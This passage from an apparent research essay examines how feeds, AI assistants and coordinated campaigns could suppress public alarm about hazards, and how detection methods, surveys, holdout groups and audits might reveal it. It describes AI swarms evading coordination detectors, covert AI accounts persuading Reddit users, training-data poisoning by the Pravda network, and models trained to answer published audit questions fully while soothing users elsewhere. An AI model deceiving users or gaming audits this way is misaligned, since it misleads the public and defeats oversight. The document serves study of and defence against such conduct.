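Concern about climate change in rich countries has fallen at about this speed. According to Gallup, 54% of adults in high-income countries called it a very serious threat in 2019 and 49% did in 2025, a drop of less than one percentage point a year while the planet was getting warmer. Hardly anyone could have detected such a small change from conversation. The figures don't show that anyone suppressed alarm, because people may have turned to other worries or come to expect that governments would cope.

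### When threats become rarer

Other experiments suggest that people might partly resist a decline by becoming more sensitive. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of faces and asked which were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to judge neutral faces as threatening. Similarly, people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rarer, and the same effect occurred with unethical requests. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it.

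In terms of signal detection theory, these people lowered their threshold when the signal became scarce. If residents react like this, a feed that removes most warnings may not leave them calm for long. Someone who no longer reads about contaminated wells might start to worry about water clouded by harmless air bubbles. The town's overall worry could then stay about the same while becoming less and less related to the solvent. The town would be no quieter, but this would still suit an owner who only wanted people to forget about three wells.

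The opposite happens when people search a picture for a target, such as a particular object among many others. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that searchers miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. They raise their threshold instead of lowering it. Levari's participants had a simpler task, sorting things they had been told to judge. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts, with no particular reason to expect a warning, is arguably closer to the person searching a picture. If so, removing some of the warnings from her feed would make her more likely to miss the rest.

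### What still gets through

Direct experience of harm is the strongest protection against a misleading calm. University of Leeds' *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026) reports that, across countries, people who have had bad experiences with the weather consistently see more risk in it. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The quiet hazards* (2026), 17% of adults said severe weather had harmed them in the past two years, down from 19% in 2023. Worry about it fell by three points over the same period. These two small changes prove little, but they are what you would expect if worry followed experience.

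Abrupt censorship can also draw attention to itself. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts studied how Instagram users in China responded when the country suddenly blocked the app in September 2014. Lantern reports that 53% of previously active users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using Instagram with software that bypassed the block. The software also gave them access to Twitter, which China had blocked years before. On the day Instagram was blocked, the number of new Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600%.

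About 80% of the first accounts these new users followed were about entertainment or sport. Yet within two days, according to Lantern, they were discussing the politics of Hong Kong, where protests were under way, as often as established Chinese Twitter users did. By blocking a photo-sharing site, the censors had led people who were previously uninterested in politics to news they would otherwise not have seen.

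Hobbs and Roberts attribute this mainly to an interrupted habit, since people who wanted their photographs back had to learn to evade the block. Roberts told Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, that visible censorship can also attract people to banned information because it suggests that the government has something to hide. Neither reaction is likely when a feed gradually shows fewer warnings, because the app still opens, it is still full of posts, and there is no block to evade. Roberts similarly says that burying information or making it slightly harder to reach works because most people online are impatient.

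The Instagram block worked on nearly half of the active users, even though they knew exactly what they had lost and software to recover it was available.

### Dangers that people can't learn about for themselves

Some dangers, such as floods, regularly give people evidence that they were wrong to feel safe, while others, such as radon, rarely do. If severe weather harms 17% of people over two years, a resident with 50 acquaintances will on average know eight or nine victims, nearly all of whom will know what harmed them.

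Suppose instead that the solvent makes one resident in 500 ill over two years, and that doctors trace one case in a hundred to the water. If each resident has 50 acquaintances, about one resident in a thousand (50 × 1/500 × 1/100 = 0.001) will know someone whose illness doctors have blamed on the water.

| Danger | Can people sense it? | Can they tell what harmed them? | Does it arrive suddenly? |
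|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Gradual warming | Only partly | Sometimes | No |
| Solvent in the water | No | Rarely | No |
| Catastrophe without precedent | Perhaps not until it happens | Only afterwards | Possibly |

People depend most on warnings passed on by others when a danger is hard to sense, its harm is slow or has many possible causes, and it grows slowly enough for their idea of normal to keep up. The same is true of a catastrophe that has never happened, even one that would be sudden and unmistakable, because by the time it ended any false calm, alarm might no longer help.

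For these dangers, neighbours' calm is also much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The other people in the smoke-filled room could at least see the smoke, so their calm might have reflected a judgment about it. The resident's neighbours can't taste the solvent any more than she can, and they may all use the same feed. If the feed has buried the article about the wells, the calm of 50 neighbours will look to her like 50 separate opinions that the water is safe, although none of them has seen any evidence.

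## Would methods for finding coordinated campaigns catch suppression?

Researchers and journalists find coordinated campaigns by looking for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. If the water company hired a hundred people to post cheerful messages about the wells, these methods might expose them. The same methods would miss a platform that moved the local reporter's article down everyone's feed, because no accounts would be acting together.

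### How investigators find a campaign

Investigators first choose a trace that accounts following a common plan are likely to share. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five: reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, quickly reposting the same account and writing similar text.

They then work out which pairs of accounts share the trace more than chance would explain. Suppose accounts pick links at random from a pool of 1,000. Two accounts that each pick ten links have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of having three or more in common, so an overlap of three is suspicious. Two accounts that each pick 300 links would have about 90 in common by chance, so an overlap of 90 isn't suspicious.

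*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast in data on a Cuban campaign. Two pairs of accounts had the same hashtag similarity score, about 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical. Given how active the accounts were, chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

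One suspicious pair of accounts is weak evidence of coordination. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if each account shared ten random links, around 40 million pairs would have three or more in common by chance. Investigators therefore draw a line between each suspicious pair and use software to search the resulting network for clusters, in which many accounts connect to one another. A cluster isn't proof either, because the software also finds clusters in random networks, as Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*.

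The last step, attribution, is finding out who runs the cluster, and it needs other evidence. Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *#PuppetMaster*, traced fake Facebook accounts in a Chinese influence operation to a seller who advertised accounts on YouTube and Telegram, probably from Bangladesh. Companies can also use their private records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. The operators had used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could examine and ban their accounts. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the posts reached few people.

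### How often the software is right

Silva and colleagues tested their method on accounts from nine operations that a platform had already identified, mixed with ordinary accounts that had posted on related topics. Given one coordinated account and one ordinary one, their best version would pick out the coordinated account about 75% of the time on average. The figure was almost 100% for a Venezuelan operation but 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing.

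Only about half of the 9,800 coordinated accounts and fewer than 4% of the 142,000 ordinary accounts had been active enough to test. Coordinated accounts therefore made up about half of those tested, a far higher share than anyone would expect on a whole platform.

Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 operations and it did better than earlier ones, but their results show how easily a search can find the wrong group. When they combined seven traces, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts their software picked out belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance, even though they had told the software how many accounts to look for. The groups it found were more tightly connected than the real operation but consisted mostly of ordinary users.

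Small campaigns are harder to find. For each pair of accounts, Iannucci and colleagues calculate the probability that the two would, by chance, act as close together in time as they did. By their formula, the practical methods they consider can detect 1,000 coordinated accounts among a million if this probability is typically below about 1 in 7 for pairs within the group. To detect only 100 coordinated accounts, the probability would have to be below about 1 in 66,000.

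When campaigns are rare, false alarms outnumber real finds, as they did with the software that flags exploitative chatbot replies. If 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are coordinated, and a test flags 90% of those and 1% of the others, it will flag 900 coordinated accounts and 9,990 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | 900 | 100 |
| Ordinary accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

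The test flags 10,890 accounts, of which about 8% are coordinated. Running a second test with the same error rates on those accounts would leave 810 coordinated accounts and about 100 ordinary ones, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The errors would often be related, because people who share the same links for innocent reasons also tend to use the same hashtags at the same time.

These errors matter for suppression because people reacting to a real danger can look like a campaign. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and shared emotions can make people act alike without any plan. If hundreds of residents shared the reporter's article on the evening it came out, they would post the same link with similar wording within a few hours. A platform that hid every flagged account could silence these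 residents while trying to protect the town from manipulation.

### When a language model writes every post

Many of these methods rely on campaign workers copying one another, which AI makes unnecessary. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that maintain separate identities, pursue a shared goal, vary their tone and content, and adjust to people's reactions with little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from people who use AI to manage several accounts. Readers can't be expected to recognise AI writing, since *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) puts their accuracy at 50% to 52%, when guessing would give 50%.

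In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested which methods still work by adding invented campaigns, with posts written by a language model, to real posts from up to 195 channels on Telegram, a messaging app. The researchers knew which channels belonged to each campaign. The table shows how often each method would rank a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one.

| What the method looks for | Campaign that leaves this trace | Campaign that avoids it |
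|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 36–53% when each channel rewords the message |
| The same link | 100% | No better than guessing when posts have no link |
| Posts within two minutes of each other | 95–97% | 42–54% when posts are spread over six hours |
| Similar meaning, in English or Russian | 100% | 87–94% when channels push a vague claim once a day instead of four times |

Even the last method, which looks robust, is not good enough at 94% when most channels are innocent. In the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would typically find at most one campaign channel. To catch eight of the ten channels in the harder of these campaigns, the method would also flag about 32 ordinary ones. Those mistakes affected 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones.

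The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every method failed there, because ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis treat this as a flaw in the simulation. But if more people write their posts with the same few assistants, ordinary channels on real platforms could also become more alike.

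A campaign to calm people could be even harder to detect, because its accounts don't need to share a claim. The cheerful accounts on the town's message board could make warnings look rare by posting about football, recipes and the weather, and software that compares meaning would find nothing to match. The timing of the posts might reveal the campaign, as it could have revealed the Chinese government's patriotic posts, which came in bursts, but a program can easily space its posts out.

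An experiment on Reddit shows that a small group of AI accounts can leave few traces. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran more than 30 AI accounts in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so they rarely appeared in the same one. For each comment, the system wrote 16 possible replies, chose the most promising and posted it after a random delay.

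The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the public in April. Jaidka and Ahmed already knew which comments to examine when they later found a common style in them. Nearly all of the comments appealed to some kind of authority, for example, and the AI accounts did so more than human commenters.

### The influencers' tracked links

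The campaigns about AI that Model Republic exposed in November 2026 left a much clearer trace. Model Republic is a news site run by The Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to be more accountable. The site's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had promoted AI-related articles in at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor.

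The trace was in the influencers' shortened links, which sent readers through a tracking address before they reached the article. The address contained one code for the influencer and another for the campaign. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI, and attributed the system to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. The evidence is stronger for some of Model Republic's conclusions than for others.

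| Conclusion | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The posts belonged to organised campaigns. | The links used the same tracking address and campaign codes. | Very little |
| Urban Legend ran the campaigns. | Many links ended at pages whose addresses named the company as the source, and an influencer who had confirmed working for it used the same system. | Confirmation from Urban Legend, which declined to comment |
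| The influencers received money. | The company's 2023 terms promised fees for results such as clicks, and one influencer advertised the work. | Records of payment for these posts |
| Particular organisations paid for the campaigns. | One post, labelled as an ad, named the pro-industry group Build American AI. Others promoted articles by an adviser to a similar group, or served the interests of the chipmaker Nvidia. | Contracts or invoices |

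Model Republic therefore says that the influencers were "likely" paid. Udinmwen (2026) dropped that caution in the headline, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, and added in the summary that the posts reached 14 million followers. But not all of an account's followers see its posts, and those who do may not change their minds. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from a Russian operation in 2016, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

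Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. But Model Republic started from the links of one right-wing marketing firm, so this count reflects what that firm's clients wanted, not the balance of all paid messages about AI. Many of the other articles attacked AI companies as "woke" or defended chip sales to China rather than addressing danger. The articles that came closest to suppressing alarm argued against regulation or mocked "AI doomers."

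Urban Legend seems to have paid by results, so it needed the links to count each influencer's clicks. Hashtags served a similar purpose in a Russia-linked campaign before Moldova's 2025 election. According to DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025), paid posters could adapt the text but had to follow instructions about hashtags, which the organisers used to measure impact. A client who pays a flat fee can do without tracked links, and so can someone running a swarm, who has no workers to pay.

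Carelessness can also expose a campaign. Congressman Brian Mast said in January 2026 that influencers defending Nvidia's sales to China had copied its talking points so closely that they "all made the same spelling error," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

Fake accounts took Nvidia's side too. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a network of more than 400 accounts that posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. The accounts had posted thousands of times since November 2025. Most of the posts were about chip exports, but some dismissed concerns about AI and calls to slow its development.

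Six of the accounts responded to a damaging story about Nvidia's chief executive in nearly the same words. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had not been able to identify who was behind them.

### Paid messages that raise fear

People also pay to make the public more worried about AI. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes a campaign by the Future of Life Institute, which wants stricter regulation. The institute announced in February 2026 that it would spend up to $8 million on the first phase. The campaign advertises on television and online, and it pays builders, teachers, parents and other ordinary people for each post that carries its messages.

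Huxiu also reports that a lobbying firm, which wouldn't name its client, offered the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder a deal to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had already scripted which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. On the other side of the debate, Build American AI offered TikTok creators $5,000 per post to say that safety rules would make America lose the technology race.

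Governments may also take part in coordinated campaigns. Berrien, in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, reports that X removed a total of 200,000 fake accounts that it attributed to a Chinese operation. Only some of them spread claims against AI data centres.

We can know that both kinds of campaign exist without knowing which has more influence, or whether people end up more or less worried than the evidence warrants. Investigators can count only the campaigns they find. Measuring the combined effect would require data on public concern over time.

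### What a changed ranking leaves behind

All these methods look for extra messages from many accounts. When a platform lowers an article in its ranking, there may be no extra messages. Every post the residents see can come from a real person with no connection to the water company, and the software would correctly classify those people as independent.

These methods would also miss suppression carried out through an assistant's instructions. A developer that told its assistant to keep people calm would change millions of private conversations, which outside investigators can't normally collect. Even if they could, similar answers wouldn't be evidence of suppression, because one model is expected to answer many people consistently. Coordination software looks for accounts that falsely appear independent, so it wouldn't flag an assistant whose answers openly come from one source.

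Both changes would still leave other traces:

- **Fewer views.** Posts about the solvent might lose much of their audience on the same day, even though their authors had nothing else in common. The reporter would see only that her own article had done badly, which happens for many reasons. She would have to compare figures with other authors, or get them from the platform.
- **Different answers.** People who had saved an assistant's earlier replies could compare them with new ones. A sudden change in the sources it cites would also be visible, as when ChatGPT began citing Reddit much less often.
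- **Company records.** Besides any written instruction, engineers usually keep earlier versions of the ranking code, test a change before releasing it and discuss the results.

Outsiders can look for the first two by repeatedly testing rankings and assistants. The third would be the best evidence of intent, but if a model had learned to reassure people through training on ratings, investigators would need those ratings instead.

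Methods for finding coordinated campaigns can help when someone outside the company manipulates a ranking or an assistant by adding material. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copied the same articles across hundreds of websites. The sites had few human readers and seem to exist so that AI developers' software will collect the articles for training. An assistant trained on the articles might repeat their claims in its own words without showing their source, but anyone can still find the duplicates on the web.

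Outsiders depend heavily on platforms for data even when studying ordinary campaigns. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, recalls that Twitter used to remove covert foreign accounts and then give researchers the data. That cooperation broke down within months of Elon Musk's takeover, as members of Congress accused platforms and researchers of conspiring to censor people. A platform has some reason to expose a campaign that abuses its service, but much less reason to hand over the records if it changed the ranking itself.

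## What measurements could reveal that alarm is being dampened?

If something had calmed the town about its contaminated wells, the evidence could appear in the solvent readings, surveys of residents, their feeds, an assistant's answers or a company's files. Researchers know how to measure all of these, but any one measurement can be misleading, so it's important to combine measurements that don't share a weakness.

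### Comparing the danger with the worry

The simplest method is to track a hazard and people's concern about it over time. For example, a laboratory could measure the level of a solvent every month while a pollster asks a new random sample of people the same question about how concerned they are. Concern that falls or stays flat while the solvent level rises would be a sign of dampening. Lloyd's Register Foundation's surveys come close to this by asking people whether severe weather has harmed them and whether it worries them.

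Sampling error limits how small a change the pollster can detect. Suppose 64% of 1,000 people in the region say they worry about their water. The standard error, which measures how far the figure typically strays by chance, is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000), or 1.52 percentage points. For the difference between two surveys of this size, it is √2 times as large, or 2.15 points. Statisticians usually want a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real change 80% of the time. To meet that standard, the real change has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which here is 6 points.

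Monthly surveys can detect a smaller change if concern drifts steadily. With 24 surveys, the standard error of the slope is 1.52 ÷ √1,150, or 0.045 points a month, where 1,150 is the sum of the squared distances in months between each survey and the middle of the period. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a detectable drift of 0.125 points a month, or 3 points over two years.

That figure accounts only for sampling error, but concern also rises and falls with the news. The last two rows of the table add this variation, using an assumed standard deviation of 3 points around the trend.

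| Surveys | Smallest change they reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Two surveys of 1,000 people | 6.0 points |
| 24 monthly surveys of 1,000, sampling error only | 3.0 points over two years |
| 24 monthly surveys of 1,000, with real monthly swings | 6.7 points over two years |
| 24 monthly surveys of 10,000, with real monthly swings | 6.0 points over two years |

If opinion itself swings between surveys, interviewing ten times as many people barely helps. Swings that last several months are worse because they look like a trend. Some declines are also too slow for any of these designs to detect. Gallup found that climate concern in rich countries fell 5 points in six years, which averages only 1.7 points every two years. Monthly surveys would need about three years to detect a decline that slow, even if sampling error were the only noise.

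The pollster should also count some behaviour, such as how many households ask for a water test, because worry and action can diverge, as they did in the fire alarm experiment.

### What would people have felt otherwise?

Detecting a change in people's alarm is easier than showing that it was suppressed. To show suppression, researchers need to know how worried people would have been without the feed or the assistant, and surveys can't measure that.

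Suppose the solvent level in a town's water doubles and the share of residents who are concerned stays at 64%. Based on earlier scares, a researcher predicts that it should have risen to 70%, so concern seems 6 points too low. But if such predictions are typically off by 5 points, a miss of 6 isn't unusual. Interviewing more residents won't settle it, because the uncertainty is in the prediction. Residents may also have good reasons to be calm, such as having bought filters, or they may be more worried about a war.

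A comparison between people who use the feed and similar people who don't can get around much of this. The figures below are invented.

| Share who worry about their water | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the feed | 64% | 62% | −2 |
| Similar people who don't | 60% | 66% | +6 |

If the feed's users would otherwise have changed as the others did, 70% of them would now worry, so the shortfall is 8 points. A pollster who surveyed only the users would have seen a fall of 2 points, well within sampling error. The war and the rise in solvent affect both groups, so they cancel out in the comparison. But the comparison costs more because it needs four surveys instead of two, and each has to be twice as large to detect the same 6 points, for a total of 8,000 interviews instead of 2,000.

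The comparison assumes that, without any dampening, worry would have changed by the same amount in both groups. It might not have, because people who avoid the feed may be older or more likely to have a private well. Researchers can check whether the two groups' worry changed in parallel in earlier years, and whether it has also diverged over a danger that nobody has a reason to play down. If users' worry about burglary also fell by 8 points, the water company probably isn't the explanation.

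Bursztyn and colleagues' comparison of counties that preferred different Fox News hosts was a study of this type, as was the comparison of Chinese cities that joined the pollution network in stages. Both used differences in exposure that someone else had created. A feed that reaches one region months before another would allow the same kind of comparison.

### Keeping some people off the system

A holdout group removes the need to assume parallel trends because its members are chosen at random, so one survey afterwards is enough. Two groups of 1,000 people would be enough to detect a gap of 6 percentage points, and two groups of about 9,000 would be enough to detect a gap of 2. A large platform could easily recruit that many people. Meta's experiments during the 2020 election, which removed the ranked feed for tens of thousands of users, show that holdouts are practical.

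Companies often test one change at a time, which can hide a large total effect. Suppose a company makes 24 changes in two years and each lowers concern by 0.2 points. Detecting the effect of any one change would take about 900,000 people in each group. Together the changes lower concern by 4.8 points, which the company could detect by comparing about 1,600 people who got all 24 with about 1,600 who got none. A company that wanted to avoid finding out could truthfully report that it had tested every change and found no effect on concern.

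Holdout groups also miss the part of the effect that spreads between people, which was four-fifths of the total in the earlier example of a calmer feed. To measure that part, the company would have to assign whole towns at random. Suppose the change in worry varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing 20 towns with the new feed to 20 without it could then detect a difference as small as about 4.5 points. Some of the calm would still spread to the towns without the new feed, through friends and national news.

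### Testing what a feed shows

Surveys measure the effect on people. An audit of the feed can show whether there was anything to cause it.

One kind of audit uses matched messages that differ only in how alarming they are. The closest precedent is *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), in which 16 language models classified invented sentences with different names filled into a blank. For example, a sentence in which someone's funding claims collapse under scrutiny should be labelled "not credible" whether the blank contains Sweden or Algeria. If the label changes with the name, the name caused the change. Across 1.9 billion data points, the models favoured richer countries and penalised defence and drug companies. The invented sentences produced much the same pattern of bias as real text, which matters for any audit that relies on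 made-up material.

Researchers could post pairs of true messages about the solvent on a feed, matched in length, timing and picture. One would say that three wells are over the limit, and the other that nine are under it. Readers may click more on one kind of message, which would also affect its reach, so the researchers would post alarming and calm pairs about road accidents for comparison. If alarming posts reached fewer people than calm ones when they were about the solvent, but not when they were about roads, that would be the sign of suppression.

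Reach varies enormously from post to post, which makes small effects hard to detect. If about two-thirds of posts get between 0.22 and 4.5 times the median number of views, researchers would need about 75 pairs of posts to detect that the feed had halved the audience for alarming posts, and about 3,200 pairs to detect a cut of 10%. Those 3,200 pairs would mean publishing 6,400 posts about one solvent, which would look very much like a coordinated campaign, and the platform might remove the posts for that reason.

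Researchers can avoid posting anything by using simulated accounts, such as those the Network Contagion Research Institute created for imaginary teenagers on TikTok. TikTok's objection to that study applies to any study of this kind. A company that recognised the accounts could also show them an unusually good feed.

Donated data come from real people, who install a browser extension or share a copy of their history. This helps if a system treats only some people differently, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with the 2% of its users who were open to manipulation. A random sample of 150 donors would include at least one person from such a group about 95% of the time. But donors volunteer, so they may not resemble other users, and the most easily influenced people may be the least likely to take part.

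Donated feeds also can't show what the platform held back. If a resident saw no posts about the wells, researchers need to know how many had been posted. King and colleagues had that information for China because they had saved the posts before the censors arrived. Elsewhere, researchers used to get it from tools that the companies have since withdrawn. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

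### Asking an AI system the same questions every day

An assistant is easier to audit than a feed because researchers can question it as often as they like. They would ask a fixed set of questions about the water every day from fresh accounts, save the full answers and record whether each one mentions the three wells. If the share of answers mentioning the wells fell from 90% to 80%, 200 answers from each period would be enough to detect the change. Human readers who don't know the dates should also rate how worrying each answer is, since an answer can include the same facts in softer wording.

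Companies already do something similar for commercial reasons. Promptwatch, an analytics company, was counting ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, which is how their fall in August 2026 came to light. Its counts were steady for three weeks, began to fall on 8 August and collapsed on 14 August. According to Klonick and DiResta, the decline began on the same day that ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches. That timing is a useful clue, and it is visible only because Promptwatch had started counting before the change.

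An earlier fall shows how hard such a series is to interpret. In September 2025, Reddit's share dropped from roughly 10% to 2%. At about the same time, Google stopped letting automated tools retrieve 100 search results at once. This may have cut off some of ChatGPT's sources, and it also disrupted companies that monitor search results, so one event could have changed both the answers and the tools outsiders used to study them. Klonick and DiResta report that it took weeks of detective work even to identify this explanation, and another analytics company doubted that it could account for the whole drop.

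A developer that learned the test questions could also train its model to answer them thoroughly and leave it soothing on everything else. Researchers can check for this by keeping half the questions secret and comparing the answers. If the assistant gave complete answers to 95 of 100 published questions but only 80 of 100 equally hard secret ones, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, so chance would be a poor explanation. Researchers also need to test the product that the public uses. A test through the programming interface may bypass the instructions that the company gives its own chatbot, and a new account has none of the history that might lead an assistant to treat a long-standing user differently.

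### Reading the company's records

Investigators with inside access could learn things that no outside test can show, such as why a ranking changed. They would look for a ranking rule that demotes warnings, an instruction to avoid worrying people, a training score that rewards fewer complaints, or an experiment that showed warnings to fewer people just before a launch.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, reviewed 3,249 standing instructions from 88 commercial AI products. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One instruction barred the assistant from discussing sensitive, personal or emotional topics and from offering guidance or support to users who persisted. Its author may only have wanted to keep a work tool on task, but a user who reported a danger to her health might have received no help.

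Lin and colleagues suggest that developers submit their instructions to independent auditors, who would keep the text confidential and publish whether it met a standard. An auditor who read only the instructions would miss anything a model had learned in training, such as the habits that Williams and colleagues produced.

A company can also choose what to show auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits of AI developers by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks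 as the system changes. They want automatic monitoring between deeper inspections, and audit findings that expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

Even honest and complete company records may not show how worried users are. Companies log clicks, complaints and time spent because they care about them, but few have a reason to measure whether users are as worried about a solvent in the wells as they should be. Researchers could see in the logs that a change halved the views of an article about the wells, but they would still need a survey to find out whether it made people less worried.

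### What can researchers obtain now?

Since October 2025, researchers in the European Union have been legally able to access some of these records under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees most of the big platforms, describes two ways to get access in its guide *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

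A researcher who wants data that anyone could see, such as public posts, applies directly to the company. To get internal data, she must first persuade a national regulator that she meets seven conditions. These include belonging to a research organisation, having no commercial interests, keeping the data secure and showing that she needs all of it. Her project must also concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, which includes threats to public health, so a study of buried warnings about drinking water would probably qualify.

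The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law, gives examples of data she can request, which cover much of what an investigation of suppression would need. They include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature. A company can't refuse simply because the data are commercially sensitive, although that may justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work inside a secure system.

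The second route has produced very little. It opened 20 months late, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 election. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi had failed to prove that they were researchers because they sent proof of their university jobs in a language the regulator doesn't accept. They don't blame the regulator. They had treated the application like a bid for a research grant, and now think it should be prepared as a legal case, with a university's lawyers and security staff involved from the start.

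Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported a Commission official's statement at the time that nobody had obtained access yet. Accounts differ on what has happened since. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on 4 September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request. Katrin Weller, a specialist in the subject, gave a talk on 16 September, and the notes on it in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) state that regulators had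 approved no applications.

The conditions are especially awkward for someone who suspects suppression, because she has to specify which data she needs and for what dates, yet she may not know which change, in which system, buried the article. The companies must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Bruns's notes describe the catalogues as superficial. She would also have to apply separately for each platform, although comparing platforms may be the best way to tell a deliberate change in one feed from a general loss of interest.

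Access to public data works better, but depends on the company. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. But Democracy Reporting International (2025) complains that TikTok makes researchers from civil society groups work in a closed computing environment that prevents meaningful analysis. The European Commission has fined X, partly over its treatment of researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission found that charging for access can unlawfully restrict research, and that a platform may not deny people access to public data just because they don't belong to an institution. Britain is further behind. In September 2026 an expert group there concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce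 publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

These rules only partly cover AI assistants. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so from January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its search function, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many ChatGPT conversations never involve a web search, and that it is unsettled whether the law applies to those. It might, if regulators treat the chat function as a system related to search. If a resident asks ChatGPT about the solvent, researchers might therefore be able to investigate the answer if it came from a web search, but possibly not if ChatGPT answered without searching. The rules don't cover assistants with fewer than 45 million users in the EU, such as one on a water company's website.

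### How monitoring could fail

Once a measurement has consequences, companies have a reason to game it, as police officers did with crime figures. If regulators fined platforms whenever concern fell behind the hazard, a platform could satisfy them by stirring up worry about cloudy but harmless water. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Keeping the questions secret is one way to do this, but it prevents the public from checking the test. A reasonable compromise is to replace each batch of questions after a year and publish the old one. It would also help if regulators treated a fall in concern only as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for a penalty.

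Monitors also depend on the channels they are supposed to watch. Pollsters recruit people through online advertisements, researchers use language models to score thousands of answers, and the public sees the results through feeds. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a tool that connects AI assistants to a library of the platforms' risk reports, which are too long and legalistic for most people to read. Scott and Jahangir acknowledge that the tool's search matches exact words and can miss passages that use different terms, but it links every passage to the original page so that readers can check it. Pollsters can similarly check their results by interviewing some people by post or at home, and researchers can have people score a random sample of the answers that a model has scored. Getting the findings to the public is harder,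 because most research has no direct outlet like a town noticeboard.

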